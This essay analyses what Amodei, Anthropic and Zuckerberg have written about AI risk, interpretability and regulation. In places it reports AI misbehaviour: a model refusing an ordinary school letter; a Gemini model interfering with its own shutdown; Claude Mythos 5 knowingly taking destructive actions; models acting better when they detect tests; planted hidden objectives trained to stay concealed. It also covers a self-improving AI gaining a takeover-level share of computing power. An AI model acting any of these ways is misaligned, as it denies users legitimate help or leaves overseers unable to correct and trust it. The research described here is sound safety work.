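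He also said that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons made up close to 5% of the cost of running some of its models. He worried that competitors might drop their filters to save money, since no law required them. Anthropic's filters are a costly signal, though 5% is fairly modest for a company growing so fast.

### What he said about stopping and slowing

Amodei wrote that "stopping or even substantially slowing the technology is fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast. He also thought authoritarian countries would continue even if every company in the democracies held back, and he saw no way to persuade or force them to stop.

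Amodei did see a path to "a slight moderation", which works in three steps:

1. Democracies deny autocracies chips and the equipment to make them, which delays the autocracies by a few years at most.
2. The democracies spend some of that lead on building powerful AI more carefully, while "still proceeding fast enough to comfortably beat the autocracies".
3. Laws and industry standards govern the race between companies within the democracies.

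This ranking is more explicit than anything in the 2024 essay. Staying ahead of the autocracies comes first, and safety gets whatever time is left over. A lab with a three-year lead might be able to take an extra year for testing, but a lab with a three-month lead could take almost no extra time, however alarming the test results were.

Strictly speaking, "untenable" describes what Amodei thought was possible, not what he wanted. He also saw "a decent chance" that much stronger action would eventually be justified, if there was stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. By the autumn he was calling for slower development.

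Amodei thought commercial incentives made restraint even harder. AI could earn trillions of dollars a year, and American policymakers had largely rejected even chip controls and modest regulation. He called this "the trap", because such a large prize makes it very difficult for a civilisation to impose any restraint at all. He accepted that competition would make it increasingly hard for AI companies to focus on autonomy risks, and concluded that only legislation could solve the problem.

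If he is right about the trap, readers have reason to be wary of his assurances, since Anthropic is competing for the same money. He said that AI companies deserved a lot of scrutiny and listed them among the actors who might use AI to seize power, but he wrote little about how the money might affect Anthropic's decisions. He also wrote that Anthropic's valuation had risen more than sixfold in a year when it openly disagreed with government policy, which suggests that speaking out had not hurt the company much, at least with investors.

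### Praise and criticism of the risk essay

In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* (2026), Jeremy Kahn of Fortune recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, gave it some of its warmest praise. His *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults* (2026) applauded Amodei for putting his principles on paper when most chief executives find it easier to stay quiet. Frazier also liked Amodei's insistence on evidence and on imposing the smallest burden that would work.

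Frazier still advised "healthy skepticism", because Amodei had a lot of money at stake. Amodei had stressed that the new transparency laws in California and New York exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Frazier pointed out that start-ups dispute whether such exemptions spare them the costs.

Mowshowitz criticised the essay for being too restrained. His *On the Adolescence of Technology* called it "a mild positive update on Anthropic" but objected to "doomerism" as a slur against people more worried than Amodei. He blamed the backlash mainly on a coordinated effort by powerful economic interests. He also thought the civilised phrase "autonomy risks" made it easy for readers to miss that Amodei was discussing how everyone might die.

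Mowshowitz replied that pessimists don't need to assume a single narrow goal, because power is useful for pursuing many goals as well as one. His logic is probably right, but the argument also requires AI systems to pursue their goals fairly consistently. Amodei's evidence that real models are a mix of humanlike characters counts against that, at least for now. Mowshowitz expected this mix to disappear as systems became more capable. He also complained that Amodei had considered AI at roughly the level of a genius and ignored the much stronger systems that a country of geniuses would go on to build.

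### From disclosure to blocked releases

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argued that transparency rules had been right for 2023 to 2025 but were no longer enough. Nobody had known then exactly what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless tests while missing the real dangers. Anthropic had repeatedly faced this problem with its own voluntary safety policy. Amodei had therefore wanted companies to publish their safety procedures and test results and to report serious incidents, so that lawmakers could write better rules later.

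He changed his position after Anthropic's bug-finding model, Claude Mythos Preview, showed that AI could threaten banks and critical infrastructure. He expected biological risks to follow, perhaps soon. Disclosure can warn the public about a dangerous model, but it does not stop a company from releasing one. Amodei proposed a system similar to the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight of aircraft:

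1. A developer trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power.
2. A qualified third party tests the model in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three risks.
3. If the tests reveal an unacceptable risk, the government can block the release, or reverse it if the model is already out.

The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. To prevent abuse, officials could use this power only for the four listed risks, and the law would include protections against political favouritism.

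In January, Amodei said the most constructive course was to seek limited rules while waiting to see whether the evidence supported stronger ones. Five months later, he said the evidence had arrived and asked for stronger rules. This counts in his favour because he had told readers in advance what would change his mind.

The proposal has a large gap because it covers the release of models but not their training. A company might still build a dangerous system and use it to speed up its own research. Amodei accepted that governments might soon need harsher measures if AI came to look less like aircraft and more like nuclear material, but he left those for later.

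Amodei wanted nearly the opposite for products that AI helps to create. New drugs typically take seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process, and he feared that a flood of AI discoveries would overwhelm it, so he asked regulators to prepare to accept computer simulations in place of some slow experiments. He also returned to the coalition of democracies, arguing that a country three years behind in AI might be as outmatched as medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War.

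### The charge of self-interest

Tegmark hinted in 2024 that arguments for scaling quickly might be an excuse to avoid regulation. Other critics later made nearly the opposite charge, that Amodei wanted regulation because it would help his company. Economists call it regulatory capture when rules come to serve the companies they are meant to restrain. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argued that more regulation would entrench Anthropic and undermine its competitors. A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai analysed the June essay and found that its proposals overlapped closely with Anthropic's commercial interests, market position and political needs.

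These rules do overlap with Anthropic's commercial interests. Chip controls hold back Chinese rivals, and a company with billions in revenue can pay for testing more easily than a small one. But the computing threshold would probably exempt most start-ups, and the regulator could block Anthropic's own best product. The overlap doesn't reveal much about motive, because someone who sincerely thought AI was dangerous and founded a company to build it carefully would want roughly the same rules as someone who wanted to handicap competitors.

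The argument continued in August, when Amodei defended regulation in a long post on X. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, said that Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American licensing offices notorious for their queues. Fortune replied that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. Amodei thought a better criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they "haven't yet delivered on our big promises". His 2024 forecast had raised expectations, though he had not missed a deadline, because he had predicted the cures for the years after powerful AI arrives.

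### The six questions across three purposes

| Question | "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024) | "The Adolescence of Technology" (January 2026) | "Policy on the AI Exponential" (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which risk? | Mainly AI-powered autocracy | Five classes, from rogue AI to loss of purpose | Four testable dangers, plus lost jobs and abuse of power |
| What order or condition? | Democracies must lead | Stay ahead of autocracies, then take care | Testing before release |
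| What would make him stop? | Nothing stated | Stronger evidence of danger, with no threshold | A government decision after failed tests |
| What cost? | None stated | Filters at close to 5% of running costs for some models | Delayed or blocked releases; possibly higher taxes |
| Who can check, and when? | Nobody named; no date | The public, through transparency laws; no date | Third-party testers and the government; no date |
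| What was he selling? | Claude models | Claude models, including popular coding tools | Claude models, plus a bill that Anthropic had drafted |

Amodei published "Machines of Loving Grace", about the benefits of AI, fifteen months before "The Adolescence of Technology", about its risks. He was already known for his warnings when he wrote the first essay, but someone who had read only that essay might conclude that he had no idea when to stop and didn't much care. The essays differ mostly because he wrote them for different purposes. This is a reason to be cautious about similar gaps in Altman's "The Gentle Singularity", which was also mainly about benefits. Those gaps probably still mean more, because Altman did not publish a comparable essay on the risks at around the same time.

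The essays' different purposes don't explain every difference between them. In 2024 Amodei thought people would keep a useful role in the economy for some time, because they could concentrate on whatever AI did relatively badly. By January 2026 he warned that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and he doubted that concentrating on such work would protect people for long. His support for mandatory testing was also a real change of policy. In all three essays, though, he wanted the democracies to stay ahead, and he never said what they should do if building powerful AI safely meant losing that lead.

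## Amodei's "The Urgency of Interpretability" and its 2027 target

In April 2025, between the first and second of his three long essays, Amodei published a shorter one, *The Urgency of Interpretability*. In it he set Anthropic the goal that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. None of the three long essays sets a deadline for safety work. The 2027 date is close enough that a reader in December 2026 can start checking Anthropic's progress.

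### From neurons to circuits

Programmers write ordinary software line by line, so when it fails they can look for the line responsible. With a language model, engineers choose only the general design and the training data, and training then adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs are good. Amodei quotes his co-founder Chris Olah's remark that such systems are "grown more than they are built".

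A model's basic units are neurons, which each hold a number that changes with the input. In image models, Olah and others found neurons with an obvious function, such as detecting cars, and saw that the car neuron relied on neurons that detect wheels. When Anthropic's founders looked for such neurons in language models in 2021, they found a few, but most neurons responded to a mix of unrelated words and ideas.

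A model has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts share neurons, which researchers call superposition. Suppose a model has two neurons and three concepts. Dogs set the neurons to (1, 0), taxes set them to (−0.5, 0.87) and rain sets them to (−0.5, −0.87). A researcher can find out which concept is present by multiplying the neurons' current values by the corresponding values in each pattern and adding the results. If the text is about dogs, dogs score 1 and the other two score −0.5. But a researcher who watches only the first neuron will see it react to all three concepts and will learn very little. If all three appear at once, the values cancel out to (0, 0) and the information is lost. Sharing works because only a few of a model's concepts are active at any moment.

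Real researchers don't know the patterns in advance and have to find them. They mostly use a tool called a sparse autoencoder, in roughly four steps:

1. They record the values of a model's neurons while it reads a lot of text.
2. They train a second, simpler network to rewrite each record as a combination of patterns from a very long list. It has to rebuild the original values accurately while using as few patterns as possible.
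3. They look at which texts activate each pattern and give it a label. AI does most of the labelling, because there are too many patterns for people.
4. They turn a pattern up or down and watch whether the model's behaviour changes as the label would predict.

Anthropic found more than 30 million features, or patterns with a recognisable meaning, in one mid-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for music that expresses discontent. When its researchers amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts, of which 30 million would be about 3%.

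Features link into circuits, in which some features activate others. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activates a feature for Dallas, which activates one for Texas, and the features for Texas and "capital" together activate one for Austin. This is better evidence of reasoning than the right answer alone, which the model could have memorised. But the research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025) reported that this method of tracing circuits worked reliably on only about a quarter of the prompts that Anthropic studied. It also reported that the method could not reliably show which concepts a model was not using, which a safety inspector would often want to know.

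### The race, and what Amodei asked of others

It is hard to test a system for dishonesty by talking to it. Amodei compared this to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may tell you something but is obviously unreliable. He thought people found the theoretical arguments about deceptive AI either compelling or laughable because nobody could catch a model "red-handed" in a deceitful thought. He wanted an "MRI for AI", a scan highly likely to find tendencies to lie or seek power, weaknesses that let users get around safeguards, and many other problems. Developers would scan a model, train it further to fix what they found, and scan it again.

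In a footnote, he warned developers to be very hesitant about training a model directly on the results of the scan. Such training could teach the model to look healthy on the scan without being healthy. Holding back could slow developers down, because training against the scan would often be the quickest way to make a bad result go away.

The urgency comes from Amodei's view that powerful AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027, while he would "bet strongly" only on a reliable scan within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. Anthropic's 2027 goal was therefore well ahead of his confident forecast. The goal and the forecast aren't strictly inconsistent, since detecting most problems is easier than diagnosing very advanced AI, but the goal reads more like an ambition than a prediction.

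He asked three groups for help:

- Other labs, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI, should put more resources into interpretability. Anthropic would try to gain a commercial advantage from it, he added, so competitors who disliked that idea should invest too.
- Governments should include interpretability in the transparency rules he then favoured, so that companies would have to publish how they use it to test models. They should not yet require the scans themselves.
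- Officials in charge of export controls should keep advanced chips from China, as he also argued in his longer essays. Here he added that the democracies could use part of a one- or two-year lead to improve interpretability.

Amodei was "quite skeptical" that even companies within the democracies could slow down to address risk, and he compared trying to stopping a freight train with your toe. He thought that only truly compelling evidence of danger might make a slowdown possible, and that interpretability was the likeliest source of such evidence. This creates a circular problem, because the research that needs more time is also the best hope of persuading anyone to allow it. Unfinished tools might still find something alarming, but the plan relies heavily on such early results.

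### Four teams and a planted flaw

One early result made Amodei more optimistic. Anthropic had deliberately given a model a flaw and asked separate teams to find it. He reported that "multiple" teams succeeded, some with help from interpretability. Samuel Marks and colleagues had described the experiment in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025).

The flaw involved reward models, programs that score a model's answers during training. The researchers wanted Claude 3.5 Haiku to give answers it believed reward models would score highly, even when it knew users would dislike them. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, they first trained it on made-up documents about 52 fictional biases, such as reward models giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit 47 of the biases. It also exploited the other five without being shown how, which suggests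 that it had learned the general aim rather than just a set of habits. They also trained it to hide this aim.

Four teams then investigated without knowing what was wrong, and three of them found it. Two of the three could use sparse autoencoders and quickly came across features related to reward-model bias. The third had no such features, but it could search the training data and make the model continue any text. It found the answer by starting the model's reply with an invented private note about what the model should remember not to mention. The fourth team had only an ordinary customer's access and failed.

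This is good evidence that outsiders need more than a chat window to audit a model. It is weaker evidence for interpretability, because the third team succeeded without it. The experiment also covered only one flaw in one model, and the task was easier than a real audit in one important way. The researchers had planted the flaw with documents that described it openly, and a flaw that emerged by accident might leave no such trail.

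A larger test followed in February 2026. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, including Marks, planted 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as a secret preference for Russia's interests, in 56 models. They trained the models not to confess, then had an AI agent investigate each one 16 times with each set of tools. The agent made ten guesses per run, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

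The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool, which did not look inside the model, raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI to write many varied openings and let the model under investigation continue them as plain text. A similar tool made the models write the user's side of a conversation. When it was used on a model that secretly gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, the users that model invented kept claiming to work at Anthropic.

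Interpretability tools did worse. On one of the easier groups of models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on the models trained most robustly not to confess, the agent was slightly less successful with them than with chat alone. Sometimes the tools found the right clue and the agent failed to use it. For a model that cheated on programming problems, a sparse autoencoder found features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code.

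Some of this is probably due to the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and expected better agents to make fuller use of a tool's clues. They also tested only planted flaws, which may be easier to find than natural ones. The detection rate on a real model could therefore be higher or lower than 58%.

### Use in release decisions

Anthropic has used interpretability on models it was about to release, as well as in laboratory research. In the clearest success, researchers stopped Claude Sonnet 4.5 from recognising a test and it behaved worse, a result of the kind Amodei described in January 2026. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. Without that step, Anthropic might have mistaken a model that was good at spotting tests for a well-aligned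 one. Nanda and his colleagues work for Google DeepMind, a competitor, so they had little reason to flatter Anthropic.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic's researchers in May 2026, presents a way to turn a model's internal state into sentences. The researchers train one copy of a model to describe a set of neuron values in words and another copy to rebuild the values from the description. If the second copy succeeds, the words must have carried much of the information. The training does not require the descriptions to be faithful, so the researchers checked important findings by other methods. They used the technique to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but did not mention this in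 its output. The technique also beat other tools on an automated auditing benchmark, which suggests that the February figures for interpretability are already somewhat out of date.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) followed in July. It describes a small set of internal patterns, each linked to a word, that show what Claude has in mind but has not written down.

These methods have also produced unfavorable findings. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, the report on testing that accompanies a new model, Anthropic wrote that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Its interpretability work indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. Anthropic released the model anyway, judging it better aligned than other developers' models and than all but two earlier Claude models.

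The 2027 goal covers finding problems but not acting on them. Anthropic came closest to linking the two in the goals it set for 1 October 2026, which *Previous goals* (2026) records. The company promised to audit any significantly more capable model before its public release, and aimed for interpretability to add something that behavioural tests could not. It had "high confidence" in the rest of the audit plan but only "moderate confidence" in the interpretability parts, which it feared might take longer than the time available before a release. Staff could usually start using a new model internally before its audit was complete.

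Anthropic retired this goal on 19 October 2026. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports that every recent system card included interpretability evidence, but that the company had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it intended. Anthropic had not yet chosen a new alignment goal. The 2027 target from Amodei's essay is not among the roadmap's current goals either.

### Humbler aims at two labs

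Amodei had urged Google DeepMind to invest more in interpretability. Eight months later, the company's interpretability team announced that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and would work on narrower problems where it could measure success. Nanda and colleagues had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In hindsight, they thought they had measured the wrong thing, because they had improved how accurately the tool rebuilt neuron values without learning whether it was useful. When they tested its usefulness, the results were often disappointing. For example, they had expected detectors built from features to work better on unfamiliar data, but the detectors mostly did not.

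They still valued the tool for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as the hidden aim in the auditing experiment. For most other purposes, they recommended trying the simplest method first. For example, when one of Google's Gemini models interfered with its own shutdown, they just read its written reasoning, which showed that it was confused about which of two instructions took priority. Once they clarified this, it always complied.

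Neel Nanda, who leads the team, was blunter in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast. Wiblin, who interviewed him, summarised his view as "probably dead" for the field's most ambitious vision. Nanda said he had become "a big convert to probes", which are simple detectors that researchers train to spot one thing inside a model. He wanted a portfolio of such methods, each adding a little confidence.

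In reply to the team's announcement of the change, one reader objected that Newton and Darwin could not have explained in advance what their theories would be good for, and that a ten-year horizon would have discouraged them. The team accepted that some researchers should keep pursuing the grander goal.

Anthropic's own interpretability team has made a similar shift. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, that the team once focused mainly on fully understanding how models work, and now favours research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, so reading what it does write reveals less. Another is that Claude and other AI systems have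 attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and someone has to work out why.

These changes are not an admission that the 2027 target has failed, because Amodei promised to detect problems, which does not require understanding everything. A doctor can diagnose a disease without knowing what every cell is doing. Dropping the aim of full understanding may even help. But Amodei had based much of his optimism on features and circuits, and researchers at both labs now expect less from a complete map of them.

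### How close the target is

"By 2027" could mean before the year begins or before it ends, so Anthropic has either under four weeks left or almost thirteen months. More importantly, Amodei did not say which problems count, how often a scan must find them to be considered reliable, or who would decide. Nobody knows how many problems an ordinary model has, so nobody can say whether a scan has found most of them. Testing on planted flaws avoids this difficulty, but no interpretability tool came close to reliably detecting most of those in *AuditBench*. Natural language autoencoders have improved on that, but one good benchmark result does not show that they are reliable.

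On this evidence, Anthropic will almost certainly miss the target if the deadline is January 2027, and will probably miss it if the deadline is December. It has still made a lot of progress. By early 2025 interpretability had helped find one flaw that researchers had planted, and by late 2026 it was regularly finding things in commercial models that other tests had missed.

Meeting the target might still leave serious flaws undetected. Suppose a model has five serious flaws and a scan has a 60% chance of catching each one. The scan will probably catch most of them, but it has only about an 8% chance of catching all five. At 90% per flaw, that chance is still only 59%.

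### Urgency and continued releases

| Question | "The Urgency of Interpretability" (April 2025) |
|---|---|
| Which risk? | Hidden deception and power-seeking; misuse by people who get around safeguards |
| What order or condition? | Stay ahead of autocracies, then spend part of the lead on interpretability |
| What would make him stop? | Truly compelling evidence of danger might make a slowdown "just barely possible"; no threshold |
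| What cost? | More investment in interpretability, with no figure; no delay to any release |
| Who can check, and when? | Nobody named; by 2027 |
| What was the company selling? | Claude models, and the prospect of AI that can explain its decisions; it was also hiring for the interpretability team |

Amodei considered it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such powerful systems work. He thought scans would likely be a key part of testing the most capable models, but he did not say that Anthropic would hold a model back until it could scan it properly, as someone who put safety first might have. Anthropic has since released a series of stronger models. By the time it released Claude Mythos 5.1, it had raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents had made the company less certain.

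Amodei would presumably reply with his line that "we can't stop the bus, but we can steer it", and then make his usual point about less careful competitors. That point may well be true, but it could be used to justify almost any release, so it can't show that a particular one was wise.

A better reply is that researchers need advanced models to study. They could not have learned how to deal with Sonnet 4.5's skill at spotting tests by studying only older models that were worse at it. That case also shows that partial understanding is useful, even if it falls short of a perfect scan. But this is an argument for building advanced models, and it supports selling them only to the extent that the sales pay for the research.

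Together, these replies make continued releases defensible, but they imply that staying at the frontier comes before safety and that interpretability has to keep up. That is close to the ranking Amodei made explicit in January 2026. The best evidence against this reading would be a launch that Anthropic postponed because its interpretability researchers had not finished. So far it has taken a smaller step. *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, describes a new 24-hour period of alignment testing before staff could use the model as an agent, with interpretability researchers among the reviewers. A day's delay is a real sacrifice, but a lab that put speed first could easily accept it too.

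## Mark Zuckerberg's two letters on personal superintelligence

Altman and Amodei worry a great deal about what a very capable AI system might do, so both see a case for testing one before release. Mark Zuckerberg worries more about who will have it. In two public letters, from July 2025 and August 2026, he argued for giving superintelligence to everyone. By the second letter, he was presenting this as the way to keep people safe. By that reasoning, a lab that withholds a powerful model may be adding to the danger.

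### From open models to "careful" ones

Meta used to release its best models with open weights, which means that anyone could download the model's files and run them. When it released Llama 3.1 this way in July 2024, Zuckerberg defended the decision in an essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He thought open models would cause fewer accidents because outsiders could examine them for faults, as programmers do with open-source software. He also thought they would help against deliberate misuse, because governments and large companies could run the same models on far more computers than criminals could. He was frank about his business reasons. Meta didn't want to depend on a competitor's closed system, as it had depended on Apple's phones, and it didn't sell access to its models, so giving them away cost it little.

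Zuckerberg was more guarded a year later in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter of about 600 words dated 30 July 2025. Field reports in *Mark Zuckerberg promises you can trust him with superintelligent AI* that it came out hours before Meta's earnings call. Zuckerberg wrote that Meta's AI systems had slowly begun to improve themselves and that superintelligence was "now in sight". He claimed that others in the industry wanted to direct it centrally towards automating all valuable work and leave humanity to "live on a dole of its output". He said Meta would give each person a superintelligence that knew them well and helped with their own goals, such as making things or being a better friend. He expected people's main computers to be glasses that see and hear what the wearer does.

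Zuckerberg overstated the contrast between Meta and other labs. Seven weeks earlier, in "The Gentle Singularity", OpenAI's Sam Altman had called for superintelligence to be cheap and widely available.

Zuckerberg wrote two sentences about safety. He said superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns", so Meta would have to be rigorous about reducing the risks and "careful about what we choose to open source". He didn't say what the concerns were, and he immediately returned to empowering people. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took the line about open source as a sign that Meta might release fewer open models. That line is weak evidence of caution, because a company that only wanted to start selling access to its best models could have written the same thing.

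### Concentrated power as the main danger

Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, dated 10 August 2026, is more than ten times as long as the first letter. Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* put it at 14 pages. Zuckerberg called balance of power "the foundation of safety". Besides the local effects of data centres, he discussed five main concerns: jobs, misuse, government tyranny, American leadership, and control over AI itself. He treated each as a question about who holds power. For example, he thought that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases they deserved to lose, but that courts would be fairer than they are today if everyone had one.

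Zuckerberg also rejected the usual idea of alignment. He argued that people's values conflict, so any single superintelligence would have to favour some people over others, and concluded that "there is no such thing as a singular benevolent superintelligence". Mowshowitz had pressed Altman on a similar problem, asking in effect who decides what people collectively want. But Zuckerberg's conclusion goes too far, because a system could favour a tax policy that half the world dislikes and still reliably avoid killing anyone. Most alignment researchers would be very happy with such a system.

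For Zuckerberg, alignment means that an agent shares its user's goals rather than those of the company that made it, within legal and safety limits. He mocked one leading model for refusing to help draft a school's letter to parents on the grounds that standardised testing was unethical.

### The cybersecurity analogy

The argument from balance of power is clearest, and probably strongest, for cybersecurity:

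1. If one person alone had a superintelligence that was expert at hacking, that person could break into almost any system.
2. If everyone had one, the owners of those systems could use theirs to find the same flaws and fix them.
3. Defenders would have more computing power than criminals, and in some cases better models too.
4. Systems would therefore end up more secure than they are now.

It helps that software is easy to repair. One update can shut out every attacker at once and reach millions of computers overnight.

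The weak point is the time between finding a flaw and fixing it. A hospital with one overworked technician may take months to install an update, while an attacker with the same AI may need an afternoon to exploit the flaw. Zuckerberg accepted that critical systems need help in the near term. He proposed that labs give the government engineers and early versions of models still in training, so that it could find and repair weaknesses before the models' public release. He also allowed that the government might need "some period of advantage" with the most advanced systems.

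Giving defenders a head start is a good idea, partly because it would delay releases very little. But it differs from Zuckerberg's thought experiment, in which everyone gets the same tool at the same time. He seems to accept that equal access isn't safe on its own, at least until AI can make most of the world's code verifiably secure.

### Biological weapons

The analogy is much weaker for biology, because nobody can update human bodies overnight. Developing a vaccine takes months even when things go well, and then people have to make it, distribute it and agree to take it.

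Wider access also adds attackers. To take invented numbers, suppose a billion people get an unrestricted AI biologist, one in 100 million of them tries to start a pandemic, and society's defences have a 90% chance of stopping each attempt. Ten people try, and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%. If the defences stop 99% of attempts, the chance is still about 10%. Society can survive a few successful hacks a year, but perhaps not a few engineered pandemics, so a defence that is good enough against hackers may not be good enough here.

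Zuckerberg's best answer is that making a biological or chemical weapon also takes ingredients and equipment, which he expected governments to find easier to control than information. He wanted regulators to approve new treatments faster so that society could respond sooner to an outbreak, and he thought labs should keep working to reduce their models' biological and chemical risks. He added that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused serious trouble with them, perhaps because doing so is less profitable than hacking.

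The point about physical materials is serious, but it relies on ordinary restrictions and has little to do with spreading power widely. The historical record is less reassuring. Few people have had both the skill and the wish to make such weapons, and AI could supply the skill. Zuckerberg said society should adjust its strategy if harmful examples start to emerge, but the first example might be a pandemic, and a company cannot recall a model's weights after releasing them.

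### Loss of control

To reduce the risk of humans losing control of AI, Zuckerberg wanted as many agents as possible, with different owners and goals, and several frontier labs whose models have different values. The agents and labs would check one another as competitors do in a market. Altman had made a similar argument in December 2015. Zuckerberg thought the most dangerous course was for a lab to train a powerful model and keep it to itself, however responsible its reasons sounded.

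Agents can check each other only if they don't all fail in the same way. If Meta supplied the same model to a billion people, every copy would have the same hidden faults. Competition between labs would help, but probably less than Zuckerberg hoped, because the labs train their models by similar methods.

Zuckerberg also argued that people won't trust an agent with sensitive tasks if it acts against their interests. He reasoned that if billions of people are using and scrutinising their agents, somebody must have solved alignment to individuals. This nearly makes alignment true by definition. Billions of people use social media feeds, which Altman gave as an example of misaligned AI. A system that behaves well only when it detects a possible test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes did, might also please its users for a long time. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, pointed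 to recent incidents in which AI models, including Meta's own, had hacked other companies. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, quote him asking why Meta thought anyone could control something "exponentially smarter".

Zuckerberg himself described the hardest case, in which a self-improving system might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same computers and could then outweigh everyone else combined while using a fraction of the world's computing power. He proposed that labs and cloud companies devote "the significant majority" of their computing power to people's own goals.

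That might not be nearly enough by his own figure. If 10% of the world's computing power went to self-improving AI that became 100 times as efficient as everything else, that AI would have about 92% of the effective total (10 units, compared with 0.9 for the rest of the world). To keep its share below half, people would have to limit it to about 1% of the world's computing power.

Zuckerberg could reply that other labs copy most innovations within months, as he said elsewhere in the letter. If everyone's agents became 100 times as efficient, people would keep their 90%. He also thought several labs might reach self-improvement at around the same time, although he admitted that nobody could count on the resulting systems being benevolent. His remedy could work if efficiency gains spread faster than a self-improving system can exploit them, but nobody knows whether they would, and such a system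 could advance a lot in a few months.

### What a word count would miss

Zuckerberg used the word "risk" or "risks" once in the 2025 letter and about 20 times in the 2026 one, roughly double the rate after adjusting for length. The increase doesn't by itself show that he had become more cautious, because one of the mentions in 2026 is about the risk of slowing down. He wrote that any policy that delayed American model releases, "even by a month", could endanger the country's lead.

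PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in the letter and none of "advertising", although Meta had earned $59.36 billion from advertising in a single quarter. The repeated phrase does show Zuckerberg's theme. It is also useful to know that he left out Meta's main business, but the omission is weak evidence about safety.

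Zuckerberg has a different theory of safety from Amodei's. Amodei would let a regulator block a model that fails its tests. Zuckerberg treats concentrated power as the main danger, and on that view blocking a release can make things worse, because the lab still has the model and the public doesn't. A critic who counts the letter's precautions will therefore underrate how seriously he takes safety as he understands it. His usual remedy for risk is to release more, which a reader impressed by how much he writes about risk may not notice.

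The theory is also very convenient for Meta. Zuckerberg wrote that most other labs were building AI for companies and governments, so individuals would have more power if Meta led. He also wanted labs to be free to train their models on the outputs of other models, which would especially help Meta because it had struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agreed that open models are important, but told Chan and Ortutay that only Meta would benefit if everyone used AI systems it had designed. Yank-Jacobs (2026) made the point more sharply in *Mark Zuckerberg’s race to the bottom*, noting that Meta is one of five companies that together own two-thirds of the world's computing power.

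Zuckerberg mostly avoided ranking speed and safety, because he treated wide release as a form of safety. He came closest to ranking them when he discussed China, writing that falling behind in AI would almost certainly be a bigger national security problem than "any specific issue we'll face in its development". That puts speed first, although he allowed that labs could take more time over new risks whenever America's lead was longer than a few months.

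| Question | "Personal Superintelligence" (2025) | "The Future is for Everyone" (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Which risk? | Unspecified "novel safety concerns"; AI that replaces much of society | Concentrated power, including power held by AI itself |
| What order or condition? | Empower people as much as possible, with some care | Stay ahead and distribute widely; reduce risks with as little delay as possible |
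| What would make him stop? | Nothing stated | Signs of harm would lead labs to "adjust"; no threshold |
| What cost? | Possibly fewer open models | Less computing power for self-improvement; engineers lent to the government |
| Who can check, and when? | Nobody named; no date | Meta's board; no date |
| What was he selling? | Smart glasses, and Meta's AI plans to investors | Personal agents, plus two models announced that day |

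Board oversight is the most definite of these commitments. Zuckerberg wrote that nobody, including himself, should make the decisions about superintelligence alone, and that Meta's independent directors would approve the company's safety criteria and review whether each release met them. This could constrain him, but he controls most of the shareholder votes, so he could probably replace directors who refused him too often.

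### What Meta released

Meta began releasing its Muse family of models in the spring of 2026. It released the first, Muse Spark, without open weights. It published the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer, on the day of the August letter, in which Zuckerberg promised to "resume" open releases. Davison (2026) reported in *Meta launches open AI model* that Glimmer has 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), comes with a licence that permits almost any use, and runs on a home computer with one graphics card. Meta said it would give developers access to the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2, but it did not release that model's weights.

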